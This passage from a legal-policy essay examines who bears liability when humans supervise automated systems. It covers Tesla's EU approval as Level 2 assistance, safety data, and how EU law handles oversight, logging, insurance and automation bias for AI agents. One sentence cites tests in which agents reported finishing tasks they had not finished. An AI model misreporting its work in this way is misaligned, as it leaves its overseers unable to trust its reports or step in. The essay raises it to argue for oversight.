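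Bonta also cites OpenAI research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Car manufacturers usually mention the difficulty of supervision in warnings to drivers, but California is using it against the developer, as a reason not to run the agents without better controls. The court hasn't yet ruled on these arguments. Even if California won completely, the case wouldn't settle who pays when a customer's clerk is supervising, because the people who should have been supervising these agents worked for OpenAI.

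## How makers respond when the label decides who answers

When a driver has to watch the road, their inattention can reduce what the manufacturer pays, as George McGee's did in *Benavides*. So a manufacturer has some reason to keep labelling its system as assistance even if the software becomes good enough to drive unsupervised. It is hard to show that any company has acted on this reason, because a system that does need supervision would carry the same label.

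### The manufacturer chooses the level

Tesla classifies the system it wants to sell across the EU as Level 2. In *Article 39*, the evidence it compiled for regulators, Tesla explains that the level reflects its "design intent" for who does what, "not the system's technological capability". It quotes the SAE standard, under which the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". A car that can drive itself through a crowded city centre can still be Level 2 if its manufacturer requires the driver to supervise.

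Tesla seems to be reading the standard correctly. A manufacturer can't sell a poor system as automated lane keeping, because UN Regulation 157 requires the system to manage every situation within its operating conditions. But a manufacturer whose system could pass that test doesn't have to take it, so a court can't infer from the Level 2 label how good the software is.

The rules for assistance do restrict what a Level 2 car may do, and Tesla complains about them at some length. It asked for exemptions from Regulation 171 that would let the car:

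- start manoeuvres by itself on any road, without reminding the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually;
- start those manoeuvres whatever state it has detected the driver to be in, even if it has just issued a warning;
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration;
- drive faster than the detected speed limit in some cases, to match the surrounding traffic.

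The request about the driver's state fits badly with Regulation 171's reliance on the driver to catch mistakes. Tesla defends the request with data on 513 million lane changes in North America. Only 2.5% of them began within seven seconds after the car warned the driver to pay attention, but that is still about 13 million lane changes. If one of those had caused a crash, the driver would be responsible under the first view.

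### From a Dutch approval to an EU vote

EU law allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. One country's authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid in that country and which other member states may recognise. The member states then vote on approval for the whole EU. Tesla approached the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in late 2024 and got its provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

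RDW stressed that the car is "not self-driving" and that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it again immediately, and they can't read a newspaper. According to Traficom, the Finnish regulator, the main difference from earlier systems is that this one doesn't need the driver's continuous physical participation. The driver's legal position hasn't changed, even though the system now does most of the physical work.

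Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that drivers in eight countries could use the system by early October. Most were small, and Tesla needed the big countries for the vote. France's transport minister had said in July that the country wouldn't approve the system in its existing form, because of speeding and weak driver monitoring.

Germany negotiated with Tesla. *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spoke with the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on 9 September. The ministry later told parliament the two sides had agreed that the car may exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, that responsibility for driving stays entirely with the driver, and that Tesla would offer to drop the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. On 6 October, Bilger backed prompt approval across the EU.

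It is a little strange for a minister and a manufacturer to agree on who is responsible, since German law already covers that. Their agreement is about responsibility for driving the car, and it can't change what a keeper's insurer owes a pedestrian or what Tesla owes for a defect. The ministry also praised the system because drivers rarely have to intervene in cities. This is consistent with leaving the driver fully responsible, because somebody still has to catch the rare mistakes. But research on attention suggests that people supervise worst when they almost never have to act.

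Tesla then made the changes. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) reports that by 10 October the company's European websites were using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving", after years of criticism that it had oversold the system as fully self-driving. The new name should make drivers less likely to overestimate the car. It should also help Tesla in court, since lawyers will find it harder to attack than "Autopilot" was in *Benavides*.

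On 3 November, RDW, the Dutch regulator, approved a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, a driver can now let the car go up to 55 km/h, down from 75. The margin also resets to zero every time the car starts. This is a sensible precaution, and it makes any speeding more clearly the driver's own choice. RDW didn't need to amend its approval for these changes, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026).

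The safety council had gone further in September, when ETSC (2026) said that the speed margin breached UN and EU rules and called on member states to reject that function and another speed-related one. A 10% margin is much less dangerous than a 50% one, but the car still breaks the limit with official approval, and the driver is responsible for the offence.

Other changes affect supervision more directly. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h and are warned earlier when their attention lapses. But a letter from the European Commission indicated that everyone involved still wanted further technical changes before approval. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the Commission moved the meeting on approval to 15 December.

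On 4 December, France announced that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen states had already accepted the system nationally, most recently Italy. If the vote fails, those national approvals will end, after six months according to Jakobi.

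To get the system approved as assistance, Tesla had to drop a misleading name, give up most of the speed margin, and tighten its monitoring. None of the published concessions makes Tesla answer for more of the crashes.

### Wider rules for every manufacturer

Tesla needed exemptions partly because the ordinary rules for assistance did not yet allow everything it wanted to sell. Regulators are now loosening those rules. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed an extension of the DCAS rules that allows overtaking without the driver's confirmation and hands-off driving on motorways. On all other roads, the driver still has to hold the wheel.

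After a working party endorses a regulation, the full vehicle forum must adopt the text and the treaty's parties must have time to object before it comes into force. In mid-April, ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) still described the amendments as "forthcoming" and said Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even these. In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* still described the EU's rules as allowing hands-free driving only on motorways.

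ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, doubts that drivers gain much from taking their hands off the wheel while they still have to watch the road. Its *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)* warns of mode confusion, where drivers lose track of which system is on and what they still have to do themselves. That confusion could matter in court, because a driver who honestly believed the car was handling everything would have a better complaint about the manufacturer's design than one who stopped watching out of boredom.

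European authorities will also struggle to find out whether the wider rules cause crashes. In the United States, manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to a federal agency, which can investigate and order recalls. The EU has no central body of this kind, and ETSC wants one. Without one, manufacturers can expand what their assistance systems do while there is little public evidence of how often drivers fail to supervise them.

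### Why BMW and Mercedes gave up Level 3

While assisted driving was expanding, two manufacturers pulled back from automated driving. When Mercedes presented the new S-Class in early 2026, it said it would remove Level 3 from its range, and BMW soon announced that it was stopping Level 3 for the 7 Series. CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Driving News* reports this, citing the German trade paper *Automobilwoche*, which called Level 3 history, "at least for the time being".

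The companies' reported reasons were expense and limited usefulness rather than liability, although a Level 3 manufacturer can't blame the driver for not watching. Both systems relied on expensive lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and worked only on motorways at relatively low speeds. BMW's Level 3 option cost €6,000. Its newer Level 2 package costs €1,450, works hands-free on motorways up to 130 km/h and stops at red lights in town. It is useful on far more journeys for about a quarter of the price, but the driver has to keep watching.

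Liability would have to be very expensive to matter as much as that price difference. Suppose a Level 3 car drives 3,000 km a year with the system on, the system injures somebody once every 2 million km, and each injury costs €50,000. If the manufacturer paid for every injury, it would owe €75 per car per year, or €750 over ten years. Injuries would have to be about six times as frequent or as costly for liability to match the €4,550 price difference. The usage and injury figures are invented, and the average doesn't account for the possibility that one software error could cause the same crash in thousands of cars at once.

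In Germany, the manufacturer often won't pay even that much, because the keeper's insurer pays first and frequently fails to recover the money. German law has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017, before either company sold it, and the basic rules on who pays didn't change in the months before the withdrawal, so they can't easily explain why the companies changed course. Level 2, the alternative, did become cheaper and more capable.

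Still, the line probably did influence the decision by making the hardware more expensive. A Level 3 system needs sensors and backups that can handle a failure, while a Level 2 manufacturer can rely on the driver at no cost. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to stay at Level 2 even if no court ever orders them to pay anyone.

Mercedes is moving to the same kind of product as Tesla. Its new S-Class will offer a Level 2 system that partly automates driving from door to door. If these cars sell well, drivers who supervise the system will become the norm, though the second view considers them the least able to do the job.

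### What the safety figures can support

Calling Tesla's software assistance would look like a way of leaving drivers with the blame if the software could safely drive unsupervised, but the label would be accurate if it couldn't. Tesla, its critics and the Dutch regulator have all relied on safety data, which differ a good deal in quality.

| Data | What it covers | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
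| Tesla's public statistics | Teslas using the system in the US, against the average US car | More than seven times as far between crashes | The cars and the crashes aren't comparable |
| Tesla's evidence for regulators | The same system in North America, against Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features | 40–69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road | Drivers choose when to switch it on |
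| Tesla's European test cars | About 1.3 million km in eight countries | No collisions that Tesla puts down to the system | Engineering drivers, and a short distance |
| RDW's monitoring | 24 million km in the Netherlands by June 2026 | No "relevant incidents" | New users, and too short for rare events |

The public statistics are the weakest. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla counted only its own cars' crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with a US rate that included much milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. Koopman, quoted in newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026), likened the comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

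Tesla sent these figures to the Swedish regulator, along with an estimate that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. The estimate assumes that Teslas using the system replace every vehicle in America, including lorries and motorcycles. RDW said it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics. Norway's road authority, which saw some of the Dutch data, said Tesla's published figures differ from that data and make the cars look safer.

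The evidence that Tesla compiled for regulators is better. It compares Teslas with other Teslas and separates major collisions from minor ones, so the critics' main objections don't apply to it in the same way. Tesla says that the results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment", and acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the journey. If drivers switch the system off in heavy rain, for example, the most dangerous kilometres count as manual driving, and the system looks safer than it is.

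A collision rate also measures the software and the driver together, which is a bigger problem for deciding who is responsible. Suppose one car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and its drivers catch 99.9% of them. Another car's software makes one every million km, and its drivers catch 90%. Both cars crash once every 10 million km, but without drivers watching, the first would crash a hundred times as often as the second. Tesla makes much the same point in its own defence when it argues that regulators should judge the driver, the monitoring and the software as a whole. If so, its low collision rates can't show that the software would be safe without the driver.

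To tell the two cars apart, a regulator would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. A low intervention rate wouldn't be enough, because drivers who have stopped paying attention also rarely intervene.

Tesla's track record in European cities is impressive but leaves the same question open. In more than 230,000 tests of single situations, such as a crossing or a traffic light, the company recorded no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77. An attentive driver can tolerate that rate if the failures are harmless hesitations, but if the driver is reading, somebody would want to examine all 77 closely.

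RDW read Tesla's file and also tested the system itself. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of RDW's own testing, on tracks and public roads, and a comparison with recent Teslas that didn't have the system. Between approval and mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands without what RDW calls relevant incidents. RDW has also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

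The 24 million km are reassuring about frequent problems but too few to judge the risk of deaths. The Netherlands has very roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so even ordinary driving would most likely produce none over that distance. The average is also only about 600 km per car. These drivers had owned the system for ten weeks at most and were probably still watching it closely, but the concern is how well they will supervise it after a year.

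Outsiders can't check much of this, because RDW won't publish how it evaluated the tests. Reuters found that Tesla had pressed the authority for confidentiality since late 2024, while RDW says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. In April RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". Carsten sees no reason why the testing details couldn't be public. A driver who takes on full responsibility for a system's mistakes has a strong claim to know at least what kinds of mistakes the regulator found.

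None of this shows that Tesla is labelling a self-driving car as driver assistance to escape liability. Finland's regulator thinks the system often makes safer decisions than a human, but questions whether drivers could safely take back control after a sudden mistake. If those doubts are justified, Level 2 is the correct label for the software, but it requires more of drivers than they can safely do.

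### Choosing the label in a contract

The provider of an AI agent has an easier time than Tesla because it doesn't have to persuade a regulator that its product counts as assistance. It can write in its terms that the customer must check everything the agent does, and still set the agent to act without waiting for those checks. Tesla at least had to monitor its drivers' eyes in return for the assistance label, whereas a software provider can require supervision without giving the customer any means of doing it.

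Suppose the company with the payment agent pays €500 a month for it. The terms make the company responsible for reviewing every payment and limit the provider's liability to one year's fees. After the €40,000 fraud, the company proves that the provider was careless. If the limit is valid, the company recovers €6,000 and bears the other €34,000. The provider will also cite the review clause to argue that it should pay less than €6,000.

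A provider could instead promise to cover the agent's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, an agent's errors cost each customer €200,000 a year, or €20,000 if the provider builds a check on account numbers. A provider with the check could cover every remaining error by charging each customer an extra €20,000 a year, while a provider without it would have to charge an extra €200,000. A buyer who can't inspect the software could learn a good deal about it by comparing the two prices.

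If the provider covered every loss, customers would have little reason to limit what the agent can reach. The provider would reasonably exclude some cases, such as when the customer had switched off the account check. But if it excludes every loss that "proper supervision" would have prevented, the promise is worth very little, because whenever a mistake gets through, the provider can say a better supervisor would have caught it.

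## What the rule would need to work for AI agents

A driver who lets a Level 3 car drive can rely on official approval, takeover requests, compulsory insurance and stored data. The buyer of an AI agent gets very little of this, so anyone who wants to apply the European line to agents has to look for substitutes.

Most of the candidates come from the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

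| What the vehicle line depends on | Nearest equivalent for agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A check against the AI Act's requirements, for high-risk systems only | An outside check of most agents |
| Stated operating conditions | The "intended purpose" that the provider writes down | Limits that the agent can't exceed |
| A clear signal of who is in control | A notice that people are dealing with AI | Any sign of whether a person is supervising |
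| A takeover request with time to act | Permission prompts and pauses | A duty to recognise trouble and keep things safe while waiting |
| A record of events | Automatic logs, for high-risk systems only | A standard record of who had control and when |
| Compulsory insurance | Voluntary business policies | A duty to insure, and a way for victims to find the insurer |

### Approval and operating conditions

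For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider itself must check a high-risk system against the AI Act's requirements before the system goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the kinds of systems that outside assessment bodies can apply to check. The list covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and biometric systems such as face recognition. "Agentic AI" appears only as an example in a leftover category for emerging technologies. An outside body might therefore check an agent inside a medical device, but no outside body has to check a payment agent.

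According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents because its general definitions already cover them, and the Commission's thinking about them is "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists many other laws that providers have to follow, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and online platforms. But none of these laws provides for an authority to certify that an agent can safely work unsupervised.

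An agent's "intended purpose", which the provider writes, looks more promising as a substitute for operating conditions, since the AI Act defines it to include "the specific context and conditions of use". But a Level 3 car also enforces its conditions, because its automated mode will not switch on in a town centre. A customer can connect an agent to a new bank account in a few minutes, whatever the manual says. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that risks often appear when an agent gets new abilities or a new setting, and may have little to do with its original purpose.

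Software outside the agent could enforce some limits. A bank could refuse any payment above €5,000 that the agent sends to an unknown account, even if the agent has classified it as genuine. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) suggests a "traffic light" system in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its risk. This would give the company something quite close to a car's operating conditions if the bank applied it, because limits that the agent applied to itself would be only as reliable as the agent.

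### Signals, handovers and records

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty covers customer-facing agents, according to AAIF's industry guide *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. A customer who writes to a company's agent therefore learns that it is software, but not whether an employee is monitoring it.

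Two proposals would give outsiders more information. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should disclose whom they act for and why. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would go further and register every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check that the agent had authority for each action before it acted, and would record how long the agent kept running after it lost that authority. That record would help a court, because a clerk who pressed stop in time shouldn't answer for payments that went out afterwards. Registering every agent seems excessive when one person may start ten in an afternoon, but registration would make more sense for agents that can move money or sign contracts.

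Most agents can wait for an answer, but an agent has to recognise that something is wrong before it can ask for help. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people set the triggers beforehand, for example by requiring a pause whenever the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, and an agent that wrongly reports success won't ask anybody to take over.

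A trigger that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement is therefore safer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before making a transfer. A mismatch would be a good reason to stop the agent and call the clerk, but businesses can opt out of the check for batch payments.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Hacker and Holweg object that recording every step an autonomous agent takes may be technically difficult and would require enormous storage. That would be a serious problem if the logs had to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, but a court needs much less to decide who had control. German law requires a Level 3 car to record when control passes between driver and system, but not to store every image from its cameras. An agent could likewise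 record which mode it was in, what it showed the supervisor, when it acted and when anyone told it to stop.

### Insurance

Nobody in the EU has to insure an AI agent, but businesses can buy cover. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began working through a start-up called Armilla to offer policies for losses from faulty AI tools. Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

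A compulsory insurance scheme would first need a way for victims to find the insurer. A pedestrian can do this from a car's number plate, but agents have nothing similar, which is one of the better arguments for some kind of register. The scheme would also need a basis for setting premiums. Insurers can charge per car, but a company may run one agent for twelve months or five hundred agents for ten minutes each, so the premium should probably depend on how much money and data the agents can reach.

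Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times, but agents that share software can all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same payment agent and each has a 1% chance per year of losing €40,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about €4 million every year. If they all come from one faulty update that would hit every company, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying €400 million. The average is the same, but far fewer insurers could afford to cover the second case.

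A scheme modelled on compulsory motor insurance would mainly protect third parties. A company whose agent paid a fraudster would need separate insurance to cover its own losses, just as drivers can choose to insure their own cars against damage.

### What the AI Act requires of supervisors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

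Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the provider must make people aware of the bias, but it occurs at the deployer's workplace, where it depends partly on how tired people are and how much work they have. The provider can improve the screen but doesn't control working hours. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26 gives deployers a parallel duty, though it doesn't mention the bias. This reading is reasonable, since training that ignored the main way supervision fails would hardly be adequate.

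They also worry that providers will only display a notice. A message telling clerks that they may trust the agent too much is about as useful as a manual telling drivers to stay alert. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. A provider could also make the opposite mistake and protect itself by having the agent express doubt about half of all payments. The clerk would then hold up genuine invoices, while the provider could point to its warnings.

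It will be hard to prove that anyone broke these rules. A clerk who approves one bad payment might have trusted the software too much, or might have checked it properly and made a mistake. Showing a bias normally requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the conditions of the job and the time stamps. If a clerk approved 300 payments two seconds apart, a court would probably not need a psychologist to establish the bias.

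However, the rules don't cover most of the cases in dispute. Paying invoices and sorting photos aren't on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. Article 14, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, also refers to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a company's loss of €40,000 is none of these. The training rule that does apply to the payment clerk is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the EU weakened in 2026. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support this.

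The AI Act also treats supervision very differently from vehicle law. A car changes category if nobody has to supervise it. In an AI system, human oversight is a requirement that follows from the high-risk category, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A provider can't free the overseer from the job by building a better system, so the Act has no equivalent of Level 3. (There is a partial exception for systems that don't pose a significant risk, for instance because they aren't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may simply defer to the system during the review, and that no authority checks the provider's reasoning beforehand.)

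### General-purpose agents and the new dates

A general-purpose agent may be able to both pay invoices and rank job applicants, and the Act treats ranking applicants as a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that the agent isn't high-risk merely because it can rank applicants. A company that uses it for hiring changes the agent's purpose and legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company then has to meet requirements about training data it has never seen, and the Act doesn't oblige the maker of the underlying model to help.

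The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Terms of service that rule out sorting applications aren't enough if the advertisements show the agent doing it.

The Commission's reading seems better, because it places the duties on the company that has the information to meet them. It would also make the label harder to abuse than in vehicle law, where a manufacturer can choose Level 2 however capable the car is. But careful providers will rule out hiring throughout their materials, and a customer who ignores the exclusion will be in the position that Hacker and Holweg describe. The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't bind courts even in final form.

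The European Union has postponed these duties by at least a year. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to slow work on technical standards and national assessment arrangements. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an agent that receives new software every month may not stay exempt for long. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

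Once the AI Act's rules apply, an authority can fine a company that breaks them, but the Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have linked those rules to compensation claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. For a deployer, that carelessness could have included failing to monitor the system as the instructions required.

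The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Somebody who loses a job because nobody supervised a hiring agent must therefore rely largely on national law to show how the missing supervision affected the result. The directive wouldn't have decided between the three views, since the claimant would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault.

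### Who is bound by an agent's contract

The law is more settled when an agent makes a contract. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it to perform them. The user can't avoid this attribution just because the result was unexpected.

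Suppose a company's agent orders 4,000 office chairs instead of 40, at €90 each. The company owes €360,000 rather than €3,600, whether or not a clerk was watching. But under an optional provision of the model law, the seller can't rely on the order if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew this or should have known. A seller that has supplied the company with about 40 chairs a year would find it hard to deny that it should have known.

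The European Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, has written model rules for digital assistants that shop for consumers. These rules too start by binding the consumer who uses the assistant, but they combine this with duties meant to keep the consumer in control of it. Consumers keep their ordinary rights, such as the right to cancel most online purchases within fourteen days. Hacker and Holweg would add a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

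This is close to the third view, because the mode doesn't matter. It is also stricter than treating the software as a human representative. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman on the ordinary rule that people aren't liable for what their agents do beyond their actual or apparent authority. Under that rule, the company could say that nobody had authorised 4,000 chairs. The stricter kind of contract rule protects a seller who trusted the order, but it doesn't determine whether the company can recover the money from the agent's provider.

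### A false invoice and a folder of photos

Suppose the company's payment agent sends the €40,000 to the fraudster because of a false invoice. Suppose also that a consumer asks an agent to remove duplicates from an online folder, and it deletes the only copies of 6,000 family photos.

The EU's new product liability rules treat these two losses very differently. The company gets nothing under them because they compensate only natural persons and exclude purely financial loss. It has to claim for breach of contract or carelessness instead.

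The consumer has a claim, because the rules cover the destruction of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Deleting originals when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court may well presume that the agent was defective, and the provider's terms can't exclude the claim. But the consumer is both the supervisor and the victim, so their own carelessness can reduce the claim, whereas a driver's failure to supervise doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes a pedestrian.

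The claim may not be worth much, either. If a backup exists, restoring the photos costs little and there may be no loss to compensate. If a recovery firm charges €600, the provider owes that amount. Losing the photos' sentimental value is a non-material loss, which the provider has to compensate only if national law allows it, and German law generally doesn't for lost belongings or files.

The three views concern who *should* bear such losses. The table applies them to both errors in each mode.

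| Error and mode | Keep the line | Move the line | Drop the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, assisted | Company | Company, if the clerk could really check | Company |
| Invoice, monitored | Company | Provider | Company |
| Invoice, delegated | Provider, if it declared that nobody had to watch; otherwise the company | Provider | Company |
| Photos, assisted | Consumer | Consumer, if the consumer could really check | Consumer, or the provider if consumers get special protection |
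| Photos, monitored | Consumer | Provider | The same |
| Photos, delegated | Provider, if it declared that nobody had to watch; otherwise the consumer | Provider | The same |

If the company bears the loss because its clerk should have noticed the fraud, the clerk usually won't have to repay the €40,000, because German courts limit what employees owe their employers for ordinary slips at work. The consumer has no employer to bear the loss.

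The views disagree most clearly in the monitored mode, where who bears the loss depends on a label. Under the second view, the company can move the loss to the provider by removing the approval click, even if this hardly changes the clerk's chance of spotting the fraud.

### Judging by real conditions

A court could ignore the label and ask whether the supervisor had the time, information, skill and power to stop this particular error. If so, the supervisor's failure would count against them or their employer. If any of the four was missing, nobody could blame the supervisor for the result.

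Research on oversight supports a test of this kind. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with enough power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Employers and software companies largely determine the overseer's power and knowledge. Self-control and intentions depend more on the overseer, but a court would excuse a clerk who lost self-control because of a seizure, and not one who didn't care. Gaube and colleagues turn similar ideas into practical questions. They ask whether the relevant information is available in time, whether the overseer can notice it, interpret it correctly and act, and whether any useful action is still possible.

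In a related area, the EU's top court has already looked past a human's formal role. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it interpreted the ban on fully automated decisions in data protection law. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court asked whether the final decision on a loan was decisively based on the automated score, even if a person at the bank could decide otherwise. A court could assess a clerk's approval the same way.

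The payment agent makes one payment every 72 seconds, so the clerk sees 400 a day. If comparing an invoice with the supplier's record takes two minutes, checking them all would take more than 13 hours a day. The clerk could press the stop button but didn't have time to check every payment. Now suppose the software highlights every new or changed account, and these make up 2% of payments. The clerk then has to make eight telephone calls a day, which take 40 minutes at five minutes each. A clerk who skipped the call about the false invoice would have no good excuse.

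The calculation shouldn't assume a fresh clerk who expects fraud, since attention fades during long periods of monitoring. A fair court would ask what a trained person could notice after seeing as many correct payments that afternoon as the clerk had.

If the supervisor couldn't have stopped the error, the court still has to decide who pays. A sensible answer is whoever took away the missing condition:

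| What was missing | Example | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The company set payments to go out immediately | Company |
| Information | The software couldn't show that the account had changed | Provider |
| Skill | Nobody taught the clerk how invoice fraud works | Company |
| Power | The software had no way to cancel a payment | Provider |

This largely matches the division that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, in which the provider controls the design and the deployer controls the workplace. A single case can involve both. If the provider shipped the software with its feature for highlighting changed accounts switched off, and barely mentioned that feature, a court might reasonably make the provider and the deployer share the loss.

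A small design decision can change who answers for the deleted photos. If the agent asks "Delete 6,000 duplicates?" without showing any pictures, the consumer can refuse but has no way of knowing that they should, so the provider answers. If deleted photos stay in a bin for thirty days and the agent sends a clear summary with pictures, the consumer has a month to notice the mistake. Even a consumer who was asleep when the agent ran then has a better chance of preventing the loss than a driver watching the road has of preventing a crash.

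For a delegated agent without such a safety net, the court has to look at what people did before the agent started. Baum and colleagues argue that constant supervision would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, while checking only the overall results afterwards comes too late to prevent some harm. They want the user to set rules and limits beforehand, inspect what the agent did and revise the rules. A user who set careless limits or never inspected the results is at fault. If the agent broke sensible limits, the provider is responsible.

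In their hardest case, the limits were sensible and the agent kept to them, but somebody was still harmed. They argue that the user owes the victim an explanation but doesn't deserve blame, and they leave open who should pay. The real-conditions test doesn't settle that either, because nobody took away a condition that mattered. A legislator would have to add a rule for these cases, such as making the business that used the agent pay.

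The main drawback of the test is that people know less beforehand. A clerk can read a label before starting work, but would learn how the test applies only when a court rules, perhaps two years later. The dispute is also expensive. If the company and the provider each spend €12,000 on lawyers and experts, together they spend 60% of the €40,000 in dispute. A judge who knows the invoice was false will also find it easy to think the clerk should have noticed.

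Fixed rules could reduce the uncertainty. A statute might presume that a supervisor had no real control if a harmful action took effect within ten seconds of appearing on the screen, or if the workload left less time for a check than the instructions required. It could also require the company or provider that relies on human supervision to prove that the supervision was workable, since they have the logs. Each presumption would sometimes give the wrong result. An alert clerk can stop an absurd payment in four seconds, while a clerk who has a minute may have no way of telling that an invoice is false.
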